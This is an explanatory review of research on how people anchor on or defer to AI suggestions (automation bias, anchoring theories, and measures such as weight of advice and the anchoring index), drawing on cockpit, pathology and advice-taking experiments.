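# Anchoring on AI suggestions: how a machine's answer replaces or distorts independent judgment

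## What does it mean for an AI suggestion to act as an anchor?

An anchor is a value or answer that a person sees before or while making a judgment, and that shifts the judgment towards it. Researchers first described the effect in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, where they noticed that people judged the items in a series against the first and last ones. The best-known demonstration, from 1974, used arbitrary numbers. Anchoring now comes up often in research on artificial intelligence, because many people make decisions with a machine's recommendation already in front of them. They often move their own judgment towards that recommendation, or don't form one at all, even when the recommendation is wrong.

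Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of this situation in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 Spanish participants to judge three criminal cases: a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. Each case included seven witness testimonies that all leaned the same way, five clearly and two less so, which gave a careful reader good grounds to judge the defendant's guilt. About half of the participants saw an incorrect assessment from a supposed AI system before giving their own judgment, and the rest saw it afterwards. Across this experiment and a follow-up, wrong assessments made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when the assessment came first.

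The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system for estimating the risk that prison inmates in Catalonia will reoffend. An official who uses RisCanvi sees the system's assessment and then clicks a button to validate or modify it. The official never records a view formed without it. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagree with the system 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't establish whether the system's assessments influence officials' judgment, because the 18% covers only the high-risk classifications and an official may agree with an assessment simply because it looks right. To measure that influence, researchers need some way of knowing what people would have concluded without the system.

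### The wheel experiment

The classic demonstration of anchoring used anchors that carried no information about the answer. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 from the wheel and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

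Since the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, the 20-point gap can only have come from the numbers themselves. The experimenters could see this by comparing the groups, without knowing what any one person would have answered otherwise. The medians were well away from 10 and 65, so most people were not simply repeating the number on the wheel. They made their own estimates, which ended up too close to it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, though psychologists have since proposed other explanations.

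Tversky and Kahneman treated this as an example of a heuristic, a mental shortcut that takes less work than a full analysis. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes heuristics as highly economical and usually effective, though they lead to errors that are systematic and therefore predictable.

### Automation bias

A separate line of research, which began with aircraft cockpits, described an effect that looks more drastic than an estimate landing too close to a number. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts an early finding. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots who used a traditional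 checklist made the same error.

Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka named this tendency automation bias in a 1996 paper. Under the definition they and their colleagues used, people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A cue here is any signal from the machine, such as an alert or a recommended action. Reading an alert is an attractive short cut because it takes much less effort than searching the instruments and weighing what they show, and on most days it leads to the same action.

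When the machine is wrong, people can make two kinds of error. They make a commission error when they act on an incorrect recommendation, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omission errors are easy to overlook in discussions of AI advice because the machine gave no advice. But silence from a system that normally raises alarms is also a cue. For example, a pilot may fail to correct a drift in altitude because no warning has sounded, even with the altimeter in plain view.

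Skitka measured both errors in the laboratory and reported the results in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to keep a target centred, watch gauges and press a button at marked points on a map. Half had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

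These people underrated the aid, putting its accuracy at about 82% when it was right 94% of the time. In a second experiment, Skitka told some students that they must verify every directive, added the word "Verify" to the directives that others saw, and put some students in two-person crews. None of these measures reliably reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that both experts and novices show it. Skitka's result fits that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the training helped but students still followed more than two of the six wrong directives.

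### Shifting a judgment and replacing it

The wheel experiment supports the claim that a suggestion shifts a judgment the person still makes. The cockpit experiments support the claim that the suggestion replaces the judgment, so the person never really makes one. Writers on AI often treat these two claims as one.

Suppose a pathologist working alone would estimate that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, but an AI system displays 70%. If the pathologist writes down 50%, a figure between the two, that is partial adjustment, and it is good evidence that some of the person's own judgment survived. Writing down 70% is adoption, which is harder to interpret because the pathologist may have copied the figure without looking, or may have looked again and decided it was right. When the only possible answers are yes and no, there is no intermediate answer, so a small shift in judgment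 and a complete replacement of it can leave the same record.

To investigate what causes commission errors, Skitka removed the need to search for information. She gave 70 students a written scenario based on the engine fire. The computer reports that engine 1 is burning, the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing, and the student must shut one of them down. Across 18 versions, she varied the stated reliability of each source, scoring each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, when it should have been well above zero if students were dismissing the gauges because the computer disagreed. Students mostly followed whichever source was described as more reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power station gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulations had failed to check the gauges rather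 than discounted them.

That is evidence for replacement, at least of the search for information, but it is not conclusive. Pilots aren't told the reliability of each instrument as a percentage, and choosing on paper is very different from reacting to an alarm. In the nuclear scenario, students also tended to side with whichever source recommended shutting the reactor down, about equally strongly for the computer and the gauges. The aid in the simulations always recommended action, so a general preference for action may explain part of what looked like deference to a machine.

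Later work found a wider range of causes. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults. They traced commission errors to incomplete checking, active discounting of contrary information, and failure to take in what the relevant display showed even after opening it. In the earlier studies they review, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not verified it properly. Failure to check properly therefore seems to be the more common cause, but some people check and still follow the machine.

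Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people never consult evidence that was within easy reach. In the strong form, they are aware of the evidence but follow the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues see the strong form as deference rather than a mere shift in judgment, because the operator treats the system as the higher authority and lets it override their own reading. On this view, a person can hand over a judgment even with all the evidence in front of them. This seems right for some cases, but it makes replacement harder to observe, because a record of what someone looked at no longer shows whether they judged for themselves.

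Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for both patterns in a single experiment. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated tumour cell percentages on 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. The researchers used "automation bias" for cases in which incorrect AI guidance overturned an expert's correct first answer, which happened at a rate of about 7%. They used "anchoring" for the general influence of the predictions on the final estimates, and found that a prediction carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier figure. This suggests that AI predictions can influence estimates considerably even when they rarely overturn correct answers. However, Rosbach and colleagues also describe anchoring as one facet of automation bias, and other researchers use the two terms almost interchangeably.

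### How a recommendation differs from a random number

Unlike the number on the wheel, an AI recommendation addresses the question the person has to answer and usually contains information about it. Moving towards an AI's estimate may well be an improvement, whereas any difference between the groups in the wheel experiment was a distortion. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, points out that starting from an initial value and adjusting leads people astray when the anchor is weak or the adjustment is too small. Neither has to be the case when someone takes good advice.

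In Skitka's flight simulation, students with the fallible aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. Relying on the aid helped overall but hurt on the few events where it failed. Skitka could call it an error to rely on the aid in those cases because the students had gauges they knew to be perfect. Jovchevski and colleagues count a response as automation bias only if such contrary evidence is available, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction without it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. Someone who asks an AI system for a forecast or a diagnosis rarely has a perfect gauge to consult, so it is much less clear whether they should have resisted its answer.

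Many AI recommendations also come with reasons, unlike the random number from a spun wheel in a classic anchoring experiment. A language model that suggests a verdict can add a paragraph of argument for it, and a reader who changes their mind because the argument is good has been persuaded rather than anchored. A bad but fluent argument may mislead the reader even if the answer alone has no anchoring effect. An experiment that shows people an answer together with its reasons cannot separate the effects of the two unless it also varies them independently.

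Hardly anyone would take a number from a wheel as their estimate of UN membership, but copying an AI's answer is easy and often sensible. The wheel experiment is therefore a model for how suggestions shift people's judgments, but we can learn little from it about whether suggestions replace those judgments.

### Two ways of running the experiment

Most studies of AI advice follow one of two designs. In the first, the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995, a person (the judge) makes an initial judgment, receives advice, and then gives a final judgment. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes this as the usual method in research on advice. The advisor was originally another person but can also be an AI system. The design is useful because researchers can compare each judge's initial and final judgments to measure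 how far that judge moved.

In the other design, people see the advice at once and give a single answer. This is closer to how officials use RisCanvi, and the wheel experiment used the same design. Because participants don't answer before seeing the advice, researchers must compare groups who saw different advice or none. Group averages can hide how individuals responded. If a third of the participants copy the AI's answer and the rest ignore it, the average moves as far as it would if everyone moved a third of the way toward that answer.

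An experiment's design also limits which claims it can test. Judges in a judge-advisor study form a view before they receive advice, so the advice can change their view but cannot save them the work of forming one. Advice can fully replace independent judgment only when it is there from the start. The experiment by Rosbach and colleagues falls somewhere in between, since the experts had already recorded an answer but saw the AI's prediction from the outset on their second attempt. That attempt came two weeks later, long enough for them to forget their first figure. Some of the measured movement may therefore be ordinary inconsistency between readings of the same image. The experts' second answers could also agree with the AI's prediction without being influenced by it, because a reasonably accurate prediction and a fresh unaided reading would both tend towards the true value.

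Advice does not always pull estimates closer when people see it first. In five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared people who saw advice before forming an opinion with people who judged first and then revised. Those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it. According to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the same research, people who judged first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice, and both groups did better than people who had no advice.

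## What mental processes could produce the pull?

The wheel experiment showed that an irrelevant number can shift people's estimates, but not how. Psychologists have since proposed several mental processes that could be responsible. Which of them is right matters for AI advice because the remedies differ. If people stop thinking too soon, more time or a stronger reason to be accurate should help. If the suggestion skews the evidence they call to mind, more time spent on that evidence may help very little.

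Suppose a clinician is estimating a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On her own she would say 40% and consider anything between 25% and 55% reasonable. Before she settles on a number, she sees "AI: 70% risk" on the screen, and she records a figure higher than 40%.

### Anchoring and adjustment

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, describe Tversky and Kahneman's account of anchoring. A person decides whether the true value is above or below the anchor, picks a first value in that direction and checks whether it seems reasonable. If it doesn't, they move further from the anchor and check again. Most people find a wide range of values reasonable, so they tend to stop near the edge of that range closest to the anchor.

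On this account the clinician thinks the AI's 70% is too high, tries 65%, then 60%, and stops at 55%. If the AI had displayed 10%, she would have worked upwards and stopped at 25%. She knows the same things about the patient in both cases, but her answers are 30 points apart.

If the AI had displayed 50%, the clinician might not have adjusted at all. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the model in which people first check the anchor itself and adjust only if it seems implausible. The clinician already finds 50% reasonable, so under this version she would write it down unchanged.

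Röseler and colleagues also turned the model into a formula. If each step has a fixed size (its strength) and takes a fixed time (the pause), and a person makes at most a certain number of steps, then the distance moved after *t* seconds is:

- ⌊*t* / pause⌋ × strength, while *t* is less than number × pause
- number × strength, from then on

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of steps. If the clinician moves 5 points every two seconds and makes at most three steps, she reaches 60% after four seconds and stops at 55% after six. Interrupting her early should leave her closer to the AI's figure. A variant called resource-rational anchoring treats stopping early as a sensible way to save time.

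One experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* fits this account well. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw the sequence starting 8 × 7 × 6, and 512 among those who saw it starting 1 × 2 × 3. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed upwards from the result, which was higher when the bigger numbers came first.

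The evidence for adjustment is weaker when people are given an anchor, as the clinician was by a machine, than when they produce their own, as these students did. If people adjust from a given anchor, paying them to be accurate should make them adjust for longer, but payment made no difference in the wheel experiment. A 2002 review by Chapman and Johnson, quoted by Simmons and colleagues, concluded that incentives reduce anchoring "very little if at all".

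Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, argued that people adjust only from anchors they generate themselves. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president may think of 1776, realise it must have been later and count forward. When asked to describe their thinking, participants mentioned adjustment only for self-generated anchors. In two further studies, participants nodded or shook their heads while answering, which was meant to make them readier to accept or reject the values they considered. The nodders stayed closer to the anchor, but only when they had generated it themselves. If this is right, the clinician does not adjust from the AI's 70%, and some other process has to explain its influence.

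Simmons and colleagues disagreed, arguing that people do adjust from anchors that others give them but often don't know which way to go. Someone who has adjusted upwards from an anchor and then gets a reason to be accurate may worry that they went too far, and move back. To test this, they asked 249 students ten general-knowledge questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, and gave an anchor for each. They told some students whether the true answer was above or below the anchor, and offered some a chance to win $100 for accuracy. The prize reduced anchoring on all ten questions among students who knew the direction, but made no difference on average among those who didn't.

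In another of their studies, 127 students answered without a reward, then revised their answers when offered one. They moved further away from implausible anchors, where the right direction was obvious, but slightly back towards plausible ones. For the clinician, the AI's figure is usually like a plausible anchor, because she doesn't know whether it is too high or too low. Urging her to be accurate could leave her estimate unchanged, or even move it closer to 70%.

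The prediction about time has less support. Across four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total, Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time pressure on anchoring in any study. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. The anchors shifted their estimates by about 1,570 km on average, but the shift was not reliably larger for people with a two-minute limit, who took about half as long as the rest. In another, 368 people saw anchors presented as another participant's answers, which makes the study more like an experiment on advice. Those under time pressure answered in about 4 seconds on average, compared with 10 for the others, but the anchoring effect was about the same size in both groups.

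The other two studies are less informative because they did not produce clear anchoring that time pressure could strengthen. When all four studies were pooled, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). This makes a large effect unlikely, at least over periods of seconds to minutes. Röseler and colleagues concluded that the current model is wrong, but they still favour some form of adjustment, possibly one in which people move back and forth.

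Some of the evidence for adjustment from self-generated anchors has also failed to replicate. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, ran three replications with 653 participants. They found that anchoring was robust, but its strength did not depend on how much people enjoy thinking, whether they did another mental task at the same time, or whether they had been warned about anchoring. This held for both types of anchor. The warning result is discouraging for AI tools, since a notice telling users not to rely too heavily on the system is a similar remedy.

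### Selective accessibility

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, pointed out that adjustment doesn't easily explain the effect of plausible anchors. In an earlier study by Northcraft and Neale, people valued a house listed at $74,900 after seeing prices between $65,900 and $83,900. All of these prices were believable, so people had no obvious reason to adjust away from them, but the prices still influenced the valuations.

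Strack and Mussweiler proposed instead that people test the anchor as a possible answer. People testing an idea tend to look for evidence that fits it. That evidence then comes to mind more easily, and they rely on it when they make their own estimate. For example, someone who considers whether the average German car costs 40,000 marks may think of Mercedes and BMW, and then give a high estimate because they have been thinking about expensive cars.

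On this account, the clinician asks herself whether the risk could really be 70%. She notices the fever and fast pulse, remembers a similar patient who deteriorated overnight, and gives less attention to the normal blood pressure. She then makes an estimate that feels independent and arrives at 55%. A clinician who adjusted from 70% could give the same figure, so we can't tell from the number alone which process produced it. But this clinician sees the patient differently than she would have on her own, and she could sincerely defend her answer by pointing to the patient's symptoms.

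Strack and Mussweiler tested whether anchoring depends on the evidence people recall or only on the number itself. They asked 32 students whether a landmark was larger or smaller than some value, then asked for an estimate of either the same dimension or a different one. A student might consider whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller than 150 metres and then estimate its width. The high and low anchors produced estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when the dimension stayed the same, but only 0.24 apart when it changed. If the number alone had caused the effect, it should have influenced both estimates about equally. The result supports selective accessibility, but with only eight students in each condition, it needs support from larger studies.

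If anchors work by bringing one-sided evidence to mind, then getting people to think of evidence for the other side, a technique called considering the opposite, should weaken the effect. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 60 German car mechanics and dealers with more than five years' experience. An experimenter asked them to value a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, telling some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000. The experts could inspect the car and had the main facts about it, but his figure still influenced their valuations. It had less influence on those who first listed arguments against it.

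Another explanation the researchers considered was that a mechanic may not want to insult a customer by valuing his car far below the customer's own figure. Asking for arguments against the figure would then give the mechanic permission to be frank, without changing what he thought the car was worth. Politeness is less likely to explain the results of a study by Chapman and Johnson, which Mussweiler and colleagues describe. Participants compared the chance of a Republican winning the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number, then estimated that chance. The digits influenced the estimates of people who listed no reasons or a reason that fitted the anchor, but had no significant effect on those of people who listed a reason against it.

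Direct tests of the memory process have been less favorable to the theory. Röseler and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that selective accessibility "has been falsified". They cite Harris and colleagues (2019), who failed to replicate a key result, and Bahník (2021), who reported that anchors do not bring to mind examples associated with their value. This is a serious problem because easier recall of such examples is the central step in the account. The finding that listing counterarguments helps still stands, but the reason is now less clear. Counterarguments could also help by convincing a clinician who is adjusting down from the anchor that 55% is still too high.

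Selective accessibility makes anchoring look much like confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for a belief one already holds. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue for separating the two, discussing an experiment in which a diagnosis suggested by the patient influenced physicians. They think doctors may treat such a suggestion as a hypothesis to confirm, whereas an anchor need not have any relevant meaning. This disagreement is partly about labels, since Strack and Mussweiler explain anchoring itself by hypothesis testing.

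Martínez and Martínez argue that fairly simple measures, such as a delay or another reference point, may reduce anchoring, while confirmation bias often needs more demanding ones, such as deliberately looking for contrary evidence. "AI: 70% risk" on a sepsis screen gives both a number and a disease, so it could cause both anchoring and confirmation bias. Martínez and Martínez suggest looking at which tests doctors order. If a clinician orders only tests that could support sepsis, that is better evidence of confirmation bias than her final estimate.

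### Attribute substitution

In both accounts so far, the clinician makes her own estimate, but with attribute substitution she may not. Kahneman and Shane Frederick set out the idea in a 2002 chapter, *Representativeness Revisited*. When people face a hard question, they often answer an easier one instead, about another attribute that comes to mind more readily, and they usually don't notice.

Much of the evidence comes from older experiments on how people judge probability, several of which appear in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. In one, people read about Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail. They ranked occupations in the same order whether they were judging how likely Steve was to have each one or how closely he resembled a typical worker in it. They seem to have answered the question about likelihood by judging resemblance.

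In a related experiment, participants read short descriptions of people drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers. Some learned that the group was 70% engineers, and others that it was 30%. The odds that a given person was an engineer should have been more than five times higher in the first case, but both groups of participants gave almost the same probabilities. They used the percentages correctly when they had no description. When they had a description with no useful information, they still ignored the percentages and said 50%.

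Instead of working out how likely the patient is to have sepsis, the clinician may answer the easier question of what probability the AI gave. That answer is already on the screen in the right format, so she writes down 70%. She hasn't adjusted from 70% or recalled one-sided evidence about the patient, because she never worked out an answer of her own. This is close to the "heuristic replacement" in the definition of automation bias, and it fits Skitka's conclusion that students in the flight simulator failed to check their gauges.

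Applying attribute substitution to AI advice stretches the original theory. Kahneman and Frederick did not count anchoring as an example of it. They thought an anchor makes one value of the quantity being judged come to mind more easily, without replacing that quantity with another. They also described substitution as a process people are usually unaware of, whereas a clinician who copies the AI because she knows it has a better record than she does is delegating deliberately, which may be reasonable.

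Researchers could adapt the engineer and lawyer experiment to test for substitution by keeping the AI's figure at 70% and changing the facts about the patient. If the clinician has replaced the question about the patient with one about the AI, her estimate should stay the same when the patient looks much healthier. If she is adjusting from the AI's figure or recalling evidence selectively, her estimate should still fall.

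### Scale distortion

Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed a rival explanation in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring* (2012). They argued that an anchor often changes how people use the response scale without changing their impression of what they are judging. After seeing 70%, the clinician may feel that 40% sounds too low for a patient who worries her moderately, so she writes 50%, even though she is no more worried than before. Frederick and Mochon found that seeing a number changed people's later answers on the same scale but not their related judgments on other scales.

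If scale distortion explains the pull of AI advice, the pull may matter less than it appears to. The clinician's percentage would shift, but her decision about antibiotics might not, unless the hospital has a rule that ties treatment to the percentage. Researchers could check this by asking for a decision as well as a number. Scale distortion does not easily explain Strack and Mussweiler's experiment with a landmark, in which the anchor had little effect when the dimension changed, even though height and width are both measured in metres. That experiment was very small, though.

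### Predictions for AI advice

For each account, the table lists what I infer should happen to someone who sees an AI's figure before answering. These inferences are not a reading of any particular theorist.

Psychologists developed these theories for other purposes, so most of the entries are inferences from the theories rather than findings. Scale distortion is left out because it makes few distinct predictions about these five things.

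| | Anchoring and adjustment | Selective accessibility | Attribute substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Answers move further from the AI's figure, up to a point | Little change, unless people use the time to find contrary evidence | Helps if people use the time to examine the case |
| Rewards for accuracy | Help if people know which way the AI is wrong | Little change | Could prompt people to examine the case, or to copy an AI they trust |
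| Considering the opposite | Helps if it makes the current answer seem implausible | Weakens the pull directly | Helps by returning people to the original question |
| Implausible AI figure | Answers stop at the near edge of the plausible range | Weaker pull, since people can reject the figure without recalling much about the case | People notice the problem and stop copying |
| Final answers | Edge of the plausible range, or the AI's figure if it is plausible | Mostly between the two views | On the AI's figure |

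Researchers have tested some of these predictions with AI advice. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues varied how much time people had to respond to the advice, and several studies record whether final answers match the AI's or fall between it and the person's own. The experiments described above on rewards, implausible values and considering the opposite used car prices, election odds and general-knowledge questions instead. Applying their results to AI advice means assuming that people treat a relevant recommendation much as they treat an arbitrary number.

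That assumption is weakest for implausible values. Even absurd arbitrary anchors can influence people. In one of Strack and Mussweiler's studies, an anchor of 140 years raised estimates of Mahatma Gandhi's age. But an absurd figure from an AI also gives the user reason to think the system has gone wrong. A clinician who sees "AI: 100% risk" for a healthy patient may ignore that figure and trust the next one less, a reaction that none of the theories of arbitrary anchors predicts.

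The way people enter their answers may also affect anchoring. Röseler and colleagues found no ordinary anchoring in two studies. In one, 290 people estimated distances between cities by clicking on a line with the anchor marked on it. A hint showed whether the true distance was longer or shorter than the anchor, and on average people moved too far away from it. In the other, 60 people chose between two possible answers, and the anchor had no reliable effect on their choices. With many AI tools, people click on a scale or choose between two options, so results from experiments in which people type a number may not apply to those tools.

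## How is the pull measured?

How researchers measure the pull depends on whether they have a first answer from each person or only other people's answers to compare with.

### Weight of advice

Judge-advisor studies usually report the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

- weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

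Suppose a valuer prices a house at 400,000, sees an AI figure of 500,000 and settles on 450,000. She has moved 50,000 out of a possible 100,000, so her "weight of advice" is 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had kept her first price and 1 if she had adopted the AI's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 346 results from 53 articles, put the average at 0.39.

Other versions of the formula treat unusual answers differently. The one in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute values, so it ignores the direction of the movement. Rosbach and colleagues divided the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the advice, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. Here is how the three versions score the valuer:

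| Final price | Weight of advice | With absolute values | Rosbach and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350,000 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 425,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 450,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 600,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |

Only the first version can tell a valuer who recoils from the AI's figure and drops to 350,000 from one who moves towards it.

If the AI's figure equals the person's first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight of advice is undefined. This is rare when people type in numbers. It affected 2.33% of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice. But when the AI is accurate, dropping these answers leaves some of people's best judgments out of the average. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* used correct answers as advice on some questions, and in all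 16 trials it dropped for this reason, the participant had been right from the start.

Scores are also unreliable when the AI's answer is very close to the person's first answer. If the valuer says 400,000, the AI suggests 401,000 and she then rounds up to 405,000, she scores 5. Researchers commonly truncate the scores, setting those above 1 to 1 and negative ones to 0. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 89 participants used a slider to estimate how much of a display was blue or orange, saw a machine's recommendation and answered again. About 26% of the scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1, probably because people can't place a slider exactly where they want it. Truncation created peaks at 0 and 1 that weren't in the raw scores, which made it look as if many people had ignored the machine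 or copied it.

However, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, who study how people take advice from each other, found real peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1 in data where only 4.6% of scores were out of range. An average hides these peaks, because the mean weight of advice is 0.5 if ten valuers all move halfway to the AI's figure, but also if five copy it and five ignore it.

Love and colleagues therefore plotted how far each person moved against how far away the recommendation was. If someone always goes halfway, their points fall on a line with a slope of 0.5. If they alternate between copying the recommendation and ignoring it, their points fall on two lines, one steep and one flat. Most plots looked like a single line, but the researchers judged this by eye, because the models they formally compared did not include a mixture of copying and ignoring. They also suggested using the slope as the measure of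 advice-taking, since it needs no truncation.

A score of 0 doesn't prove that the advice had no effect. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* raises the possibility that people use advice even when they give it zero weight. For example, a valuer who sees an AI figure close to her own may keep her price but become more confident in it.

### Regression weights

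A regression can estimate the weights from many answers at once:

- final estimate = constant + *b*₁ × first estimate + *b*₂ × advice

In the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, proposed a multilevel form of this method and argued that it could also be used to study anchoring.

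Regression still works when the advice equals the first estimate, but it is difficult to use it to separate the effects of two similar predictors. A first estimate and a piece of advice are usually similar because both are estimates of the same true value. The pathologists read each image afresh after two weeks, so the regression would have given the AI's prediction a positive weight even if they had ignored it.

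That spurious weight can be large. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across the images, and the first reading, the second reading and the AI's prediction each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The weight on the AI is then 25² / (2 × 25² + 15²), or about 0.42, even though the AI had no influence on the second reading. On the same assumptions, Rosbach and colleagues' 0-to-1 score would average 0.5, close to the 0.51 they observed.

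These assumptions are probably too harsh. An expert's two readings likely share some errors, which would lower the spurious weight. The experts were also more accurate when they had the AI, which suggests that they used it. But no group read the images twice without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the 0.44 is due to the AI's influence.

### The anchoring index

Neither of these measures is available when people see the AI's figure first, because they never record an estimate of their own. Researchers can instead borrow a method from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. A calibration group answers without any anchor. Other people see an anchor set at the 15th or 85th percentile of that group's answers, so the anchors are about equally extreme on every question. The resulting anchoring index, in the form given in *An Experimental Study on Anchoring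 Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment*, compares the two anchored groups:

- anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the 1974 wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. If everyone gave the anchor the same weight and their own view the rest, the index would equal that weight. It can't be compared directly with the average of 0.39 for real advice, because people in judge-advisor studies have already committed themselves to an answer when they receive the advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring on one's own first estimate among the proposed reasons why people discount advice.

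The index also combines the effects of the two anchors. If clinicians who see no AI figure give a median sepsis risk of 40%, those who see 70% give 55%, and those who see 10% give 34%, the index is 21/60, or 0.35. But the high anchor moves the median half of the way from the unaided 40% to the anchor (15/30), while the low anchor moves it only a fifth of the way (6/30). Calculating these one-sided scores requires a group without an anchor. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* had no such group and used an official prevalence figure instead. This makes anchoring hard to distinguish from ordinary ignorance, because people who already overestimate a risk will appear to have moved towards a high anchor.

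Medians can also hide differences between individuals. If 51 out of 100 people in each group copy the AI, both medians equal the AI's figures and the index is 1, even if the other 49 ignored the AI. Researchers need to look at the individual answers as well.

Measuring an individual's susceptibility to anchoring is harder still. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, gave 78 people a high or low anchor on each of a series of general-knowledge questions. The anchors shifted the group's estimates on 14 of the 17 questions analysed. The researchers then calculated four kinds of susceptibility score for each person, but a person's scores were barely consistent from one question to another. The best of the four had a reliability of 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the rest had a reliability of effectively zero.

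One likely reason is that two of the scores used the true value in place of the answer the person would have given unaided. The Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, is 2,962 metres high, and the high anchor was 5,332. Someone who answers 4,147 appears to have been pulled halfway to the anchor, but may have thought all along that the mountain was that high. In *Assimilation to External Cues*, Rebholz, Röseler and Groß reanalysed three published experiments and found no reliability for individual anchoring scores but high reliability for advice-taking scores. Perhaps people have fairly stable habits in using advice but no stable susceptibility to anchors. However, the experiments also differed in other ways, and advice studies record each person's own first answer for comparison.

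### Yes-or-no answers

For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, had 216 people judge whether patients had cardiovascular disease and whether the home team had won a football match. Participants saw a model's answer only if they had given a different one. This happened 2,669 times, and they switched in 44.77% of these cases.

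The switch rate alone is weak evidence of bias, because a switch can be an improvement or a mistake. In each disagreement here, exactly one side was right, and participants' accuracy in these cases rose from 37.69% to 47.47%. Together with the switch rate, this rise implies that about 27.3% of the disagreements ended in a switch from wrong to right and 17.5% in an overturn, where a participant gave up a correct answer for wrong advice.

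There were about 467 overturns, and how common they look depends on what one divides by:

- 5% of all 8,640 decisions
- 17% of the disagreements
- 46% of the cases in which the person was right and the model wrong

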